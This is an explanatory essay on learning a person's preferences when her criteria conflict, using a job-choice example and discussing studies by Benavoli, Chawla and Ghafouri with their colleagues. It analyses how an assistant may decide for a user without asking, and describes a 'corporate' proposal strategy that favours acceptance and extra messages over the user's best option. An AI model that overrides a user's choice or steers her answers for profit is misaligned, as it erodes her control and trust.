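With two utilities, this model produces noise but no majority cycle. When pay and free time favor different jobs, she chooses one job if the weight is above some threshold and the other if it is below. Her more frequent choice is therefore the one she would make at her median weight, and a single weight gives a transitive ranking. With three utilities, there is no such median, so cycles are possible. The woman who thinks about one randomly chosen criterion at a time is an extreme case.

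A learner that knows the model can infer a good deal from how noisy each comparison is, but it can't use forced choices to find the gaps in her preferences. This is because a large disagreement between the utilities with a weight that hardly varies gives the same choice frequencies as a small disagreement with a weight that varies a lot. In the first case, pay and free time may favour different jobs, which leaves a gap, while in the second they may favour the same job by different amounts, so that she has a clear preference.

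Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose letting people keep more than one option. In a simulation, they placed options on a line and gave each one two hidden utilities. A simulated person dropped an option if another was better on both utilities, and otherwise kept both. For example, she kept an option with utilities of 9.1 and 8.88 alongside one with 9.47 and 3.05. From 100 such choices, the system recovered the shape of both functions but not their exact values, since any rescaling that preserves the order gives the same choices. The simulation shows that the method can work when both utilities vary smoothly and the person follows the rule, but it did not test the method on real people with mixed feelings.

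### Why forced choices can discourage a system from asking

Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant whose goal is to maximise a person's utility without being told what it is. The assistant can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let her accept or refuse it. They prove that if the assistant has no uncertainty about her utility and models her choices as noisy, letting her decide is never the best option.

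The woman's choice between A and C shows why. Suppose the assistant is certain that A is worth 0.2 more to her than C. If it asks, there is a 25 per cent chance that she will pick C, which would leave her 0.05 worse off on average, so it will choose A for her. The assistant treats a choice of C as a mistake, but she would make that choice by weighing pay against free time in a way she considers reasonable. The forced comparison makes her look unreliable and gives the assistant a reason to decide without asking her.

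If she can say that the jobs are incomparable, and makes no mistakes, no alternative is better on every utility than letting her decide. Suppose she has job C, and the assistant could switch her to A. In the model she refuses any change that isn't an improvement, so if the assistant asks, she stays with C. If it acts without asking, she gets A. Neither result is better on both utilities, so the theorem is too weak to rule out switching her without permission. Benavoli and colleagues say that in such cases the assistant remains undecided and does nothing, but that requires a further rule.

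### Fitting a mixture of orderings

Each weight in the last model gives the woman a different ranking, so her choices come from a mixture of rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fit such mixtures without assuming that the rankings are weighted sums of the same few utilities.

Their model has several components, each with its own score for every option. For each comparison, it first draws component k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ the choice is then a coin toss, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry formula with that component's scores:

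p(x,y) = Σ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(rₖ(x) − rₖ(y)))) ], summed over k

Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five components, with a prior that favours using few of them.

The data came from seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared 50 jokes, 50 people in a self-driving car dilemma called the Moral Machine, 50 American cities by population, and 50 isotopes by half-life. The researchers varied the wording, the labels and the order of the options.

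The researchers first tested whether any single ordering with independent noise could explain the choices. Choices produced that way must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The researchers used 1,000 simulated data sets for each case to estimate how large the violations would be by chance, and the real violations were larger in nearly every case. The violations persisted when the wording and order stayed fixed. When choosing whom to sacrifice, for example, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

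Choices can violate this condition without forming a cycle. In the earlier example, the woman chooses A+ over A every time and A over C 75 per cent of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity would require her to choose A+ over C every time. She does so 81 per cent of the time, although her usual choices follow the ranking A+, A, C. A violation rules out a single score with the same kind of noise in every comparison, but a person with one ranking could also violate the condition if they found some comparisons harder than others.

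A better reason to use the mixture is that it predicts well. The researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the missing choices from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

The next table gives the effective number of components for two of the tasks. This measure counts each rarely used component as less than one.

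| Source of the choices | Moral Machine | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human crowd | 2.57 | |

Four of the models needed two or more components to rank cities by population, even though there is only one correct order, so the number of components is not a count of values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third in two components and 41st in the main one, when it is 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion".

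The highest counts, 4.89 and 4.86, are the least certain. They are close to the limit of five, so a larger limit might have given more components. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered a single set of scores almost perfectly. With five components, the correlation between true and estimated scores was still 0.95, but the estimates for the rarest components were much less accurate. Recovery failed when there were many similar components or when most choices were random.

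None of this is evidence about an individual person, because the human choices came from a crowd. The model divided those choices into a component for protecting vulnerable people (59 per cent), one for protecting people of high status (26 per cent) and a small third one. This result could come from three groups of people with settled views or from one population of conflicted people.

Using the method on one person would also raise the problem that choices between pairs don't reveal the mix of rankings behind them. If the woman ranks the jobs ABC half the time and CBA the other half, she will choose each job half the time in every comparison. The same is true if she alternates between BCA and ACB, so the choice frequencies can't show which two rankings she has. Which of these mixes the fitted model gives will depend only on its prior and its assumptions about the scores. Asking her to rank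 all three jobs at once, or to make all three comparisons in one sitting, would distinguish the two cases.

### Answers made up when asked

Both models assume that the woman's utilities or rankings exist before anyone asks about them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotators' answers do not reflect a preference they already had. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people give opinions on questions they have never thought about, and give different ones a few months later. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

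Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in existing data. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which the same annotator scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted them by likely cause:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
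| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Failure of the rating task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply about insurrection leaders scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the table doesn't show what share of all answers are made up. The classification also depends largely on the content of the exchange. The researchers counted an answer as having no preference behind it if the exchange gave no plausible reason to have one, so it is unsurprising that all the greetings fell into that group.

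A second data set, PluriHarms, tests the effect of wording. The same people rated the harmfulness of pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of cases the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another request for much the same thing. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Nobody has yet shown that a reward model trained without those annotators' ratings would be better.

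These are ratings, not choices between options, so some of the differences may come from using the scale differently on different days. A person could do that and still rank the responses the same way each time. But the results suggest a problem for the latent-weight model. If the woman chooses A over C 75 per cent of the time, her average weight on pay may reflect how often the questions mentioned pay first as much as it reflects her own preferences.

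She seems to have some stable values behind her choices, since she never turns down a pay rise. Someone with no preference at all would respond to A+ as haphazardly as to A. A system could therefore learn that pay and free time both matter to her before it learns how she trades them off, and she may have no settled trade-off to learn.

### Acting only when the utilities agree

Suppose a system has learned the woman's three criteria and must now narrow down her job offers. The most cautious rule is to discard a job only if another is better on every criterion. She has two more offers. D is slightly worse than A on every criterion, and E scores 2.5 on all three. The system can discard D, but it has to keep A, B, C and E, because none of them is worse than another offer on all three criteria.

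Benavoli and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which keeps only options that are best on at least one utility. A is best for pay, B for interest and C for free time, so the rule rejects E. This seems a poor result, because E is second best on every criterion and might well be the job she would like most. If the set of utilities also includes weighted averages of the three criteria, the rule keeps E, which has the highest score when the weights are equal. The system's designer therefore has to decide whether the person choosing could reasonably want a compromise between her criteria, or only the best job on one of them.

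Waiting for agreement has a drawback, because inaction also has consequences. If nobody replies to the employers by Friday, she will have no job, which two of her criteria would rank last and free time would rank first. Because the criteria disagree about whether she should take any job at all, a system that acted only when they agreed would let all the offers expire.

As with an oligarchy of criteria, a series of swaps can leave her worse off. The system might exchange A+ for C and later C for A, which loses her the pay rise. It can prevent this by recording the jobs she has given up and never accepting a job that is worse than one of them on every criterion where the two differ. But her options would then depend on which jobs she held earlier.

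### Keeping options open

When the utilities conflict, the system could try to postpone the decision, perhaps by asking the employers for another month or recommending a job that she could easily leave. This is sensible if the conflict is likely to resolve itself, for example because she will soon know whether she can afford her mortgage on C's salary.

If the jobs are incomparable, or on a par, waiting another month may not help her choose, and she will lose a month's pay and perhaps an offer. A system that always keeps options open will also favour jobs with short notice periods over jobs that require a commitment, although notice periods aren't among her criteria. And it can't determine whether a delay is worth a month's pay without making the sort of trade-off it was meant to avoid.

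### Asking, and influencing the answer

Asking her is often better than waiting, and the system can use a set of utilities to choose what to ask. It needs to ask whether she prefers A to C, but not whether she prefers A to D.

Asking a person questions takes up her time. When Benavoli and colleagues include a penalty for each message, the assistant should let her decide only if it expects to gain more than the penalty. An assistant that is certain of her utility then never asks, even if she makes no mistakes. They suggest that a person who wants to stay in control shouldn't penalise the assistant for asking.

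A less obvious problem is that asking the question can change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues describe human values as a target "partially formed by the asking". Mentioning the woman's mortgage or her children could change whether she chooses A or C, just as talking about either one could change how she resolves a cycle.

The risk is greater if the system benefits from a particular answer. Benavoli and colleagues compare several ways for an assistant to choose its proposals, including a "corporate" strategy that picks the one the user is most likely to accept. If the assistant knows her utility and she makes no mistakes, this strategy may propose anything better than what she has now, even though it could propose the best option. Benavoli and colleagues point out that companies that charge by use would profit from the extra messages.

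The system could reduce its influence by asking her on two different days, once with pay first and once with free time first, and by letting her say she can't compare the jobs. Doubling the number of questions makes sense for choosing a job but not for choosing between two drafts of an email. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small sample of the questions may be enough to show whether a data set has this problem.

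Even if she can't say which job she prefers, she can still decide which one to take, and the system can accept it on her behalf. But on Levi's account, she may take A for its pay without having resolved the conflict between pay and free time, so the system shouldn't conclude that pay matters most to her. If it did, and showed her only well-paid jobs next year, her later choices would seem to confirm a preference she never had, because she would no longer see the jobs with more free time.
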